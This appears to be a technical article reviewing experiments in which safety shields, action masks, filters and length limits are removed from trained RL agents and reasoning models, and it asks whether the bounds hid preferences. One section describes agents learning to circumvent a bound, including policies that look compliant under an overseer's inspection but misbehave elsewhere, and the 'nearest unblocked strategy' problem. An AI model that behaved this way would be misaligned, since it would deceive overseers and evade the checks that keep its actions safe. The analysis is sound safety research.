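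With a clip, the ambiguity is limited to situations where the best permitted action lies on the bound. If 7 is the best setting for a light load, a fully trained controller must propose 7, because no other proposal produces it. Removing the clip won't change the controller's behaviour under that load unless it resumes training. If 10 is the best permitted setting for a heavy load, any proposal of 10 or more does equally well. An engineer can therefore search the log of executed actions for situations where the motor runs at exactly 10 and check those first.

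This reasoning covers only situations that occurred in training. Oh and colleagues define the filtered problem only for safe states, because a perfect filter never lets the agent leave them. Without the filter, a single proposal of 100 could overheat the motor and put the controller in a state that never occurred in training. Its next action would depend on how its network generalises.

They also tested the idea on a simulated car that had to either reach a goal without hitting obstacles or circle quickly without crossing a wall. A filter simulated the consequences of each proposed action before allowing it. The car committed no violations during training, as any sound filter would ensure, and its final scores matched or beat those of two standard methods.

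### Clipped rewards

Engineers often clip the reward instead of the action. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play dozens of Atari games, limited every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both count as 1. Huang and Ontañón's training code rescaled rewards and then clipped them, usually to between −10 and 10.

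An agent that receives a distorted reward for eating a ghost isn't under a hard bound, because it can still eat the ghost and see what happens next. It therefore gets plenty of experience of the action. A controller whose actions are clipped at 10 receives accurate rewards for permitted settings but has no experience of anything higher.

Removing a reward clip also has a different effect from removing an action clip. Pop-Art, a method that Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, made reward clipping unnecessary by continually rescaling the values the network learns to predict. They noted that clipping rewards can lead to qualitatively different behaviour, since an agent that sees the full scores may learn to chase ghosts. But removing a reward clip changes behaviour only through training. It has no effect on a frozen policy, which doesn't use rewards, whereas removing an action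 clip may let the same policy run the motor at 100 within a second.

### Incentives to get round a bound

How an algorithm assigns credit also affects whether it learns to circumvent a bound. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. An agent with an adversarial state incentive takes the slower route mentioned earlier, steering towards situations where the bound constrains it less. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive shapes its current choices or its policy so that the bound doesn't trigger, for example by making the policy look harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

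Algorithms that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can have both incentives, because they test whole policies with the bound in place and keep those that score well. Q-learning that credits the executed action has neither incentive, because it converges to the policy that would be best without the bound, and that policy gains nothing by avoiding the bound.

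Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the next action instead of the best available one. If it uses the next action that was actually executed, its estimates account for future interference from the bound, so it can learn to avoid situations where that interference occurs. But it chooses its current action as though that action were certain to go through, so it has only the state incentive. If it uses the next action the policy would have proposed, it behaves like Q-learning and has neither incentive. In Langlois and Everitt's small simulated tasks, the algorithms differed as the theory predicted. Evolution strategies learned to look compliant under inspection and misbehave elsewhere.

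These results depend on the algorithm crediting the executed action. If Q-learning records the proposed action instead, the bound becomes part of the environment's response, and the algorithm learns to work around it like any other obstacle. Langlois and Everitt add that an agent that ignores a supervisor's modifications to its actions will also fail to avoid damaging itself in ways that alter its later actions.

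An engineer whose bound sometimes lets actions through faces a trade-off. Q-learning with executed credit has no incentive to disable the supervisor, but it learns the true value of 100 and will use it as soon as the supervisor is removed. It also keeps proposing 100 openly, which Langlois and Everitt consider an advantage because it shows the overseer that something is wrong with the reward. An algorithm that adapts to the supervisor may stop proposing 100, but it has an incentive to get around the supervisor.

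When designers block a strategy without changing the goal behind it, the agent tends to move to the best remaining strategy, which is often similar to the blocked one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Suppose the engineer caps the motor's main input at 10, and the controller adds power through a second input. When she caps that input too, the controller starts loosening the brake.

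How much an agent would give up to find such a route depends on the utility available beyond the bound. Agent A is nearly satisfied at 10, so it wouldn't give up 1 unit of utility for a workaround, whereas B and C would give up that much to escape the cap altogether. A, B and C know their utilities at every level, but a trained controller that has never been above 10 has no utility figures for that range to act on.

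The controller can still find a workaround by chance, because exploration can reach any route that isn't blocked. If the second input takes the motor to 12, the controller receives the full reward for 12 and can learn from it. With B's reward, each small increase raises the reward, so the controller can improve step by step. With C's reward, it would have to get past 16 before it did better than at 6. If it did get that far by chance, the controllers trained on C's and D's rewards would no longer receive the same rewards, and further training could make them behave differently even with the main input still capped.

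## Experiments that removed the bound from trained agents

An agent trained under a bound gets little or no direct information about what the bound blocks, so the obvious experiment is to remove the bound and observe the agent. Huang and Ontañón did this with their masked agents in a simple strategy game. Each agent controlled a base and a worker on a square map, and earned 1 point when the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought the resource back to base. A game lasted at most 200 steps.

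At every step, the agent chose a cell of the map and gave a command to the unit there. Usually only the cells containing the base and the worker were valid. The mask blocked the other 14 cells on the smallest map and the other 574 on the largest. Without the mask, choosing one of those cells wasted the step. The table gives averages over four training runs for each map size, and its last column covers agents that trained with neither a mask nor a penalty.

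| Map size | Score with mask | Score after removal | Invalid cells chosen per game after removal | Score of agents never masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 30.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.3 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

Huang and Ontañón emphasise that the agents still did something useful after the mask was removed. On the three larger maps, agents trained without a mask rarely earned a point, because so few of their commands reached a unit.

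The comparison is fairer on the smallest map, where both kinds of agent learned the task. There, the never-masked agents chose about 2 invalid cells per game, compared with 64 for the agents that lost their mask. The agents trained without a mask had wasted steps on invalid cells during training and learned to avoid them without being penalised.

An agent can make many invalid choices while strongly favouring the valid ones. On the largest map, about 75% of choices were invalid, if games ran for the full 200 steps. That leaves roughly 12% for each of the two valid cells and an average of 0.13% for each of the 574 blocked cells, so the agents chose a valid cell about 90 times as often as a typical blocked one. Most choices were still invalid because masking had left each blocked cell with a small probability, and these added up.

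### Switching off a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) removed a shield partway through training and let the agents keep learning. The experiments used six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, a rover must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. In another, an agent must reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. The shield uses a model of where each move can lead, and blocks any action that could put the agent in a position from which no strategy guarantees safety.

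The agents trained for 5,000 episodes (attempts at the task) using a basic policy gradient algorithm. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers either switched the shield off at once or phased it out by lowering the probability that it operated from 1 to 0. As that probability fell, a growing share of unsafe actions got through and had their usual bad consequences. The table shows the average number of safety violations across the six tasks.

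| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures as violations per episode, but an agent can have at most one violation in an episode, so they must be counts. On that reading, the agents that suddenly lost their shield had a violation in about 47% of their remaining 4,000 episodes, compared with 63% of 5,000 episodes for agents that never had a shield.

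The 502 violations came after thousands of episodes of unshielded practice, so they don't show what the agents would have done if the researchers had frozen the agents' weights when they turned off the shield. Carr and colleagues expected that turning off the shield suddenly would leave an agent too reliant on it. They say the agent keeps some good habits but still has to learn which actions are unsafe.

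Phasing the shield out gave the agents time to learn this while the shield still caught many of their mistakes. That is partly why the total of 27 is low, but the agents also had far fewer violations after learning. This benefit depends on continued learning, because gradual removal would only have delayed the mistakes of agents with frozen weights.

Agents whose shield had been removed also did better than agents that never had one, because they had found the goal. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one with a shield reached the exit after about 47. In a task with patrolling robots, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner and scored about −100, compared with a best possible average of 991.

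### Snake players without their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in a two-player version of Snake, where never-shielded agents did better. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by making the other snake crash by cutting it off. As a player approaches a junction, the shield calculates the chance that each corridor will lead to a collision within a set number of steps, and blocks any that are too risky.

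The researchers trained the players with a neural-network version of Q-learning for 270,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, they paused training and ran 1,000 games without the shield. Because the players never trained without the shield, these games are a cleaner test of what they had learned with it.

Some of the shields also deducted 100 points from the player each time they blocked a corridor, the same penalty as for losing a game. The strict version blocked corridors with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the permissive version blocked only those with more than a 50% risk.

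One set of players had a cautious reward, which gave nothing for cutting off the opponent. With the shield off, the players in this set that had trained without one collided least. Penalties from the strict shield reduced collisions significantly, but players trained with them still collided more than those trained without a shield. Players trained with penalties from the permissive shield avoided collisions no better than players whose shield gave no penalties.

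A second set had a reward that encouraged risks: 10 points for an apple, 100 for any win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. After training, each player played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 | 143 |
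| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four players were almost equally good, so a test under the bound would have missed the differences between them. The last column measures how much each player depended on the shield. Penalties reduced the dependence, but even with the strict shield's penalties it was more than three times as large as for the player trained without a shield.

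Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties worked poorly because of their timing. A blocked corridor might lead to a crash only several moves later, or not at all. A player that crashes gets its bad score immediately after the move that caused the crash, which makes the cause easier to learn. They conclude that a player trained behind a shield should keep using it.

### Dependence or desire

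In the strategy game and in Snake, the agents earned less after the bound was lifted. The masked agents' score fell from 40 to about 17 on the two largest maps. The risk-taking Snake player that trained with a shield and no penalties averaged 93 points with the strict shield and 39 without it. If the bound had been keeping these agents from something their reward favours, they should have earned more without it.

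The rewards also gave most of these agents no incentive to take the actions the bound blocked. Choosing an invalid cell in the strategy game earned nothing. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, the blocked actions could lead to outcomes such as a collision, which carried a penalty of 1,000 points in three of the six tasks. The failures after removal are therefore evidence that the agents depended on the bound, rather than that they had a concealed preference for the blocked actions.

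The risk-taking Snake players come closest to a test of desire. A player earns 100 points for cutting off the other snake, but has to get close enough to risk a crash. A corridor with a 2% risk of collision could be worth taking if it raised the chance of winning by more than a few percentage points, but the strict shield would block it. Könighofer and colleagues observed that all three kinds of shielded player concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples and staying out of its way.

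However, adding the shield to the player that had trained without one raised its wins from 870 to 913, so on balance the moves it blocked did more harm than good. The shielded players probably learned an aggressive style that worked because the shield prevented crashes. Without the shield, they kept this style and started to crash. The shield had hidden a real tendency to take dangerous corridors, but that tendency wasn't a better way to win.

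A fall in reward doesn't rule out every kind of hidden preference, because training can give an agent a goal that differs from its reward. Such an agent might consistently pursue something beyond the bound and earn less as a result. The pattern of its choices would help to reveal this. For example, if 150 invalid choices per game were scattered over hundreds of cells, that would suggest the agent never learned what to avoid, while 150 concentrated on one cell would need another explanation. The totals that Huang and Ontañón report are compatible with both patterns.

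### The missing comparison

A direct test of concealed preference requires a blocked option that yields more reward than anything the bound permits. It also requires a second agent, trained on the same reward without the bound, to show what an agent would choose if it had learned freely. The experimenter would freeze both agents' weights before removing the bound from the first.

Blocking a harmful option as well would help. Once the bound was lifted, an agent that had merely depended on it might take both options indiscriminately, while one with a concealed preference should favour the profitable one. If the formerly bounded agent chose the profitable option about as often as the never-bounded agent, and avoided the harmful one, that would be good evidence of a concealed preference. If it stayed within the old limit, the experimenter could conclude that it had no active preference for the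 profitable option, at least in the situations tested.

The result would depend on whether the bounded agent had any information about the higher-reward option, for example from a stored goal that covers it or a bound that occasionally lets an action through. Such a test could use limits on the length of a language model's answers, since longer answers can receive more reward.

Carr and colleagues found a case in which an agent does better by breaking the bound. When they made the rover's episodes very short, an agent without a shield risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shielded agent never reached it in time because the shield made it turn back to recharge. This setup already has a blocked option that would improve the agent's performance and a never-bounded agent for comparison. To complete the test, an experimenter would freeze the shielded agent's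 policy, remove the shield and see whether the agent also risked running out of fuel.

In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) trained robots to reach a goal while a filter corrected any action that would have taken them into danger. Some of the hazards were circles on the ground that a robot could pass through. The reward counted only progress towards the goal, so here too the unsafe route, straight through a circle, would earn more than a detour. An agent trained behind the filter with a standard algorithm and no further incentive kept triggering it. This would happen if the policy favoured the shortcut, but a policy can also keep proposing actions beyond the bound because correction carries no penalty.

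### Training agents to do without the filter

Sun and colleagues wanted a policy that would stay safe after they removed the filter. Instead of penalising the size of each correction, they used a simulator to compare two futures, one following the proposed action and one following the corrected action. The imaginary cost of a proposal is

imaginary cost = φ(state after the proposed action) − φ(state after the corrected action)

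where φ is a score that rises with danger. A tiny correction can prevent a serious collision, and this cost would then be large even though the correction was small. The algorithm treats the cost as a constraint and tries to keep the largest value in each episode at or below zero, so a higher task reward isn't supposed to compensate for a dangerous proposal.

If the policy never incurs an imaginary cost during an episode, the robot provably follows exactly the same path without the filter, because the filter would not have corrected any of its actions. The guarantee covers only episodes with no corrections. A policy that meets the constraint on average may still occasionally propose an unsafe action, and from then on its path without the filter can differ from anything it experienced in training.

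After each of 200 rounds of training, Sun and colleagues tested the policy for 10,000 steps without the filter. Violations fell to nearly zero, while the reward stayed competitive with that of other methods. In the one setting where they compared the two, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction. Since a route through a hazard circle would have earned more reward, the low number of violations is evidence that an agent can learn to stay within a bound despite an incentive to cross it. But the algorithm had to train the agent explicitly to do so.

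*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) proposes a method with a distillation step, which teaches the policy to imitate a controller that acts through a safety filter. The paper also tests agents trained without this step. In its hardest setting, three agents have to reach their goals without hitting each other or any of four obstacles. Once the filter was removed, agents trained without distillation collided in 98.3% of episodes when trained with the SAC algorithm and in 8.0% when trained with IQL.

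The difference probably comes from how the two algorithms handle actions they have no data on. IQL keeps to actions like those in its data, whereas SAC can move towards any action that its value estimates favour, including actions the filter always corrected. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine whether removing the filter causes occasional or almost constant collisions, so the 98.3% is probably a poor measure of any preference for colliding.

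Agents trained with the distillation step never collided in their training setting. When the researchers put 16 agents together without further training, agents trained with the step collided in 2–13% of episodes, and those trained without it collided in every episode. The paper attributes the collisions in every episode to training data that contained no crowded situations close to a collision. IQL's low collision rate of 8.0% without the step in the training setting was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a crowd.

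The step alone trained the agents to imitate the controller but gave them no incentive to improve on it. Giving more weight to the task reward raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%. No agents collided in the training setting at any weight, but collisions in the 16-agent test increased with the weight, so testing only in the training setting would have missed this increase.

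Other researchers keep the filter and don't expect the policy to be safe alone. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward contains no safety term, and a separate component learns to correct its actions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies for competing robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections by the filter. The paper calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, as Oh and colleagues also recommend. These systems may rarely trigger their filters, but their designs don't guarantee how the policies would behave without them.

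### Whether training history predicts new choices

An agent's reward doesn't determine how it will behave in situations it never trained in, but its training history may help predict that behaviour. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that navigate small mazes. Each training maze contained a goal with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. In their first analysis, 12 agents trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then on a second.

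Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that never appeared in training, and none of these 108 agents had ever had to choose between two objects.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

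Agents' first goals also affected their later choices. For each second goal, 12 agents finished training on it after starting with different first goals. These agents had the same task in the final training mazes, but their choices in the two-object mazes still reflected the colour and shape of their first goals. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent favoured that feature more and the new goal's other feature less. Agents that do the same task can therefore have different dispositions, and in this experiment their training history helps to distinguish them.

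Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict choices from history alone. It summarises an agent, whose network has 4.8 million parameters, as a list of ten numbers, w. The value of an object to the agent is φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and S is a table of how strongly each feature affects learning and how much the agent confuses one feature with another. The agent is more likely to choose an object with a higher value.

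The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting w until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, V. If w starts at zero, the value of any other object after training on a goal is

V × (φ_object · SSᵀφ_goal) / (φ_goal · SSᵀφ_goal)

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the goal. With Brown and Young's estimates of S, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value, but a red plus sign only about 29%. The agent would therefore tend to follow shape rather than colour. If it then trains on a second goal, the simulation starts from the w learned on the first, so the first goal still influences its choices.

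Across 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze, the method predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut choices, but it had been fitted to those same data. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives tested. A version that used only the last stage did worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order.

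These results support a modest version of the second premise, that an agent has a disposition about options it has never faced. A network trained by trial and error can have consistent preferences among such options, and they need not be accidents of its weights. But Brown and Young used only maze tasks, one network design and one training run for each sequence of goals, and they didn't train any agents under a bound. Most of their test objects shared a colour or shape with something the agents had trained on, whereas a motor setting of 100 differs from a setting of 10 in amount, and its effects may be entirely different.

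The persistence of early goals matters most for agents that had no bound at first, like the drivers in the speed-limiter trials. An engineer could use records of such an agent's earlier training to look for preferences that the bound now hides.

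## Language models trained under a length limit

Developers who train language models usually limit the length of each answer and often raise the limit later, which lets researchers measure what happens when a hard bound is lifted. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special token that ends the answer. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it gives a final answer, which can take thousands of tokens. Long answers make training expensive, so developers set a maximum, such as 8K (about 8,000 tokens). The software truncates (cuts off) any answer that reaches the maximum, whatever the model would have written next.

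Suppose a model receives no information about its limit, and a developer raises the limit without training the model further. Apart from random variation, an answer that used to end at 5K will still end at 5K, because nothing has changed up to that point. Only answers that used to be cut off can get longer. If L is the length an answer would have without a limit and T is the limit, then

increase in average length per extra token allowed = P(L > T)

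Raising the limit by one token increases the average answer length by the share of answers that the limit truncates. If that share is 42%, one more token of limit adds 0.42 tokens to the average, and doubling the limit from 8K to 16K adds at most about 3.4K. The average length can't jump, because it never rises by more than the limit does. Accuracy can rise by at most the share of truncated answers, since the other answers stay the same.

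### Punishing or ignoring truncated answers

The limit can also change the model itself, depending on how training treats truncated answers. In *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the model writes 16 answers to each maths problem. A correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns −1. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

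Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while four wrong answers and four that hit the limit get −1. The average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the truncated answers have an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong ones. A truncated answer gets this advantage even if it was one line away from the correct result, so the model learns to finish sooner.

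The developer can instead leave truncated answers out of the update, so that the model learns nothing about length from them. In *DAPO*'s tests on a model with 32 billion parameters, this raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

*DAPO* also added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Adding this penalty to a version that already included another improvement raised the score from 38% to 41%.

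Answers may grow longer once truncation is no longer punished. *VL Norm* (2025) compared ignoring truncated answers with applying a gradual length penalty, using a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a number puzzle. Ignoring truncated answers produced the longest answers and the gradual penalty produced the shortest, but neither improved performance.

Researchers disagree about whether ignoring or punishing truncated answers during training better prepares a model for a higher limit. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the description of a family of coding models, reports that a model trained at 32K could work at 64K because truncated answers were ignored in training. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring them in an early stage of training brought no benefit later at 32K. Punishing them made the model use fewer tokens and didn't hold back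 its later improvement.

### Raising the limit with the weights fixed

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on easy maths problems with limits of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens. They then tested each version with limits of up to 32K and no further training. The version trained at 4K did best when the test limit was 4K, but it gained nothing between 8K and 32K because it tended to stop early with a wrong answer. The version trained at 8K kept improving as the test limit rose to 16K and then 24K. At a test limit of 16K, it did better than the version trained at 16K.

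Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to how training treats failed answers. When an answer ends with the wrong result, training makes the model less likely to stop there, so it may go on to check its work or try again. But answers with more checks and attempts are also more likely to hit the limit, and training discourages the ones that do. A 4K limit left too little room for the longer answers to succeed.

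A simplified calculation shows why room for more attempts can help. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, attempts are independent, and the language model always recognises a correct result. Then k attempts all fail with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8, four attempts all fail 41% of the time and sixteen all fail 3% of the time. If the language model can't recognise a correct result, more attempts help little.

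They found this contrast in two tasks. In Countdown, which involves combining numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model could check its answers fairly well. After training with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens, it kept solving more problems as the test limit rose to 8 to 16 times the training limit. In multiplication, the model was poor at checking its work, and a test limit 16 times the training limit improved its accuracy by at most 2%. Teaching the model to check its multiplication before this training allowed it to benefit from the higher limit. A model that tries, checks and tries again can continue past the old limit because the procedure has no fixed length, much as the planning controller's search could extend to higher settings.

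In other cases, models trained under a limit still give shorter answers after it is raised. A study by He et al. tested a model under a 32K-token limit before and after training it under an 8K-token limit. Its average answer length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed about the same.

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve polynomial equations under limits ranging from 128 to 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit above 256 did not clearly improve accuracy on new polynomial problems, but accuracy on arithmetic problems, which were not part of the training, kept rising with the training limit. The pattern was the same when every version had 4,096 tokens at test time, so the tighter limits had changed what the models learned.

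Under the two tightest limits, behaviour changed suddenly during training, while the bound was still in force. Rewards stayed near zero for tens to hundreds of passes through the data, then began to rise just as the average answer became much shorter. The model eventually gave answers with little intermediate reasoning.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, point out that a model trained under a length limit is rewarded only for answers that end within it, so it learns to stop near the limit even when it has more room. If it does continue, it is in conditions it never trained on and often repeats itself. About 20% of answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, were unfinished at 8K tokens, but virtually none were at 16K. They took this as a sign that the model's training limit was about 16K. Raising the limit further would therefore change almost nothing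 by itself.

Wu and colleagues got round this by having the model summarise its reasoning, discard the original text and start a new stretch of up to 16K tokens from the summary. The model could then use a total of 192K or 256K tokens without writing any stretch longer than it was trained to write. The table compares this method with an ordinary answer and with further training at 32K. The scores are percentages on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of science problems.

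| Test | One answer, up to 16K | Repeated summaries, same weights | One answer after training at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 54.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 48.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 40.9 | 46.3 | 42.1 |
| FrontierScience | 23.3 | 29.5 | 21.5 |

The original model could therefore benefit from far more reasoning than it did unprompted. Training it to reason from summaries raised its HMMT score to 66.3%.

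### Raising the limit during training

In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 8K tokens for 1,040 steps, 16K until step 1,520 and 24K after that. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, which comes from the same project, reports DeepScaleR's AIME 2024 scores for the three stages as 33%, 38% and 43%. The model also had many more training updates before each later score, so the gains don't show the effect of the higher limit alone.

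Agentica's published description, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, lists the starting model's score as 22.9% when the 8K stage began but 28.8% in the final comparison. The weights are the same, so the difference may be an immediate effect of the length limit.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined DeepScaleR's training logs in *FASTCURL* and found that the 8K limit truncated about 42% of answers at the start of training. Some of the truncated answers were to hard problems that needed long reasoning, while others were to problems that listed many conditions, which the model checked repeatedly. One answer, to a puzzle about how much money five shoppers had, was 74,706 characters long. A high share of truncated answers therefore shows that the limit binds, but not that longer answers would be better.

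Song and colleagues also trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8K tokens, then 16K, then 24K, when its answers averaged 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They continued training from there with different limits, and the average score on five maths tests was 57.5% at 16K, 56.5% at 24K and 56.6% at 32K. Since the average answer was already far shorter than 16K, the higher limits probably affected few answers.

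Answers can also get longer without getting much better. *R-Horizon* (2025) raised the limit from 8K to 16K and then 32K, each time after performance had levelled off. Answers became significantly longer in the 32K stage, but scores hardly improved.

Some developers raise the limit when there are signs that it is constraining answers. *AgentMath* (2025) raised its limit automatically whenever more than 10% of answers hit it, from 48K to 72K at step 120 and to 96K at step 280. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) moved to a higher limit once the length of answers had levelled off. The share of truncated answers is the most that can change immediately when the limit is raised, but developers also use that share, or a plateau in length, to predict the benefit of further training. The results from Song and colleagues and *R-Horizon* suggest that these predictions are less reliable than the ceiling on the immediate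 change.

Raising the length limit in stages can also do lasting damage. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model that had already learned to write answers of up to 64K tokens. Training it with shorter limits first made its answers shorter and lowered its performance. A final stage at 64K didn't fully reverse the drop, and training at 64K throughout gave better results. The paper concludes that the shorter limits had made the model "unlearn" its long answers. DeepScaleR's staged training did work well, perhaps because many of the answers its first limit cut off were repetitive.

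*Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) compared training limits of 4K, 8K and 16K, along with a reward for using fewer tokens. Answers became shorter under all three limits, but the 4K limit substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning. The 16K limit improved performance with only moderately longer answers.

### Long answers and hidden preferences

These experiments rewarded correct answers, and longer reasoning was only a means of earning that reward. Longer answers after a developer raises the limit therefore don't show that the model had a preference for length itself. They may not be more accurate, either. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with limits of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens developed different patterns of reasoning, and that the higher limit led to longer answers. But answers shorter than 256 tokens were right more than 80% of the time,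 while those longer than 1,024 were right less than 30%. The paper suggests that long answers often reflected confusion.

The models had also been trained on long texts before the length of their answers was limited. Setlur et al. note that developers often train language models on texts of up to 128K tokens, then reduce the output length to around 32K in later training. The models that Luo et al. and He et al. started with had already learned from a larger model to reason at length. These models are therefore more like the drivers in the speed-limiter trials, who had driven freely first, than like an agent that was limited from the beginning.

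The drivers went back to speeding once the limiter was off, but GLM-4.5 didn't fully recover its performance at 64K. A hard bound can therefore weaken an established disposition when it also affects the rewards that shape the agent. This is evidence against the third premise, that training leaves the disposition in place.

The experiment by Xue and colleagues comes close to the missing comparison described earlier. Longer reasoning seemed to help with arithmetic, the weights stayed fixed when the limit rose, and other models had been trained with more tokens. Even when given 4,096 tokens, models trained under tight limits did worse on arithmetic than those other models, which suggests that they had no hidden tendency to reason at length that only the limit was suppressing.

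A model may keep an ability that it doesn't use by default. Raising the limit alone would have changed little for the 4-billion-parameter model in *Reasoning Cache*, and an engineer who tried only that might have wrongly concluded that more reasoning couldn't help the model.

Some newer models also receive an input that indicates how much to write. For the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this input is a requested level of reasoning effort, and training penalises answers in proportion to their length. The model learns to adjust the length of its answers to the requested level, so a higher setting can lengthen even answers that used to end well below the limit. The share of truncated answers is then no longer an upper bound on the immediate change.

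## What tests under tight limits can establish

If a limit will stay in place after deployment, tests should cover the agent and its limit together. A motor that can never receive more than 10 is safe from a setting of 100, even if its controller proposes one. Testing the agent alone could mislead. An engineer who tested the shield-trained Snake players only without their shield would have rejected players that did as well as any others when the shield was on.

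Suppose an engineer runs an agent 1,000 times behind a safety filter and sees no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

An upper bound of 0.3% may not be low enough, since that rate would mean 3,000 violations in a million runs. The engineer would need about 300,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Short runs wouldn't reveal an agent that finds a way round the filter only after months of use.

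### When the filter did the work

The filter's log might record interventions in 200 of the 1,000 runs. If the filter intervenes only when the agent is about to commit a violation, the agent attempted a violation in 20% of runs. The upper bound of 0.3% applies to the agent and the filter together. Without the filter, the engineer should expect violations in roughly 20% of runs, and perhaps more, because a successful violation can lead to situations the filter never let the agent reach. Real filters also block some harmless actions, so she should check a sample of the 200 runs before counting them all as attempted violations.

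The 200 attempts are good evidence about the filter. It stopped every one, so by the same calculation the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about 1.5%. If there had been only two attempts and it had stopped both, the upper bound would be 78%, and she would learn very little about the filter from its clean record. If she later puts a different agent behind the filter, and that agent makes one similar attempt in every run, it could cause violations in up to 1.5% of runs, five times the original bound.

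If the filter never intervened and the agent received no information about it, every run would have gone the same way without the filter. If the filter would also have caught any violation, the 0.3% figure applies to the unfiltered agent in the same kinds of situation. It doesn't apply to an agent that adapts its proposals to the limit, as agent C can.

An action mask leaves no interventions to count, but the engineer can record how much probability the policy gave to forbidden actions before the mask removed them.

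### Evidence for a looser limit

Suppose the engineer wants to raise the motor's limit from 10 to 20. If the controller's weights are frozen and it receives no information about its limit, its logged proposals show exactly what it will send first. A proposal of 13 that used to reach the motor as 10 will now reach it as 13. The log can't show what happens next, because running the motor at 13 may put the controller in a state it has never been in before. Proposals above the limit are also weak evidence of a preference, because training with clipped outputs can produce them even without one.

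She can also count how often the motor runs at exactly 10. For this controller, that share is an upper limit on how many settings would change immediately if the cap were lifted, like the share of truncated answers for a language model. But one changed setting can alter everything after it, so she should count the runs that reach the cap at least once. If 1% of settings are at the cap, spread at random, 63% of runs with 100 settings contain at least one. For an agent like C, the count would be zero even though the cap constrains it.

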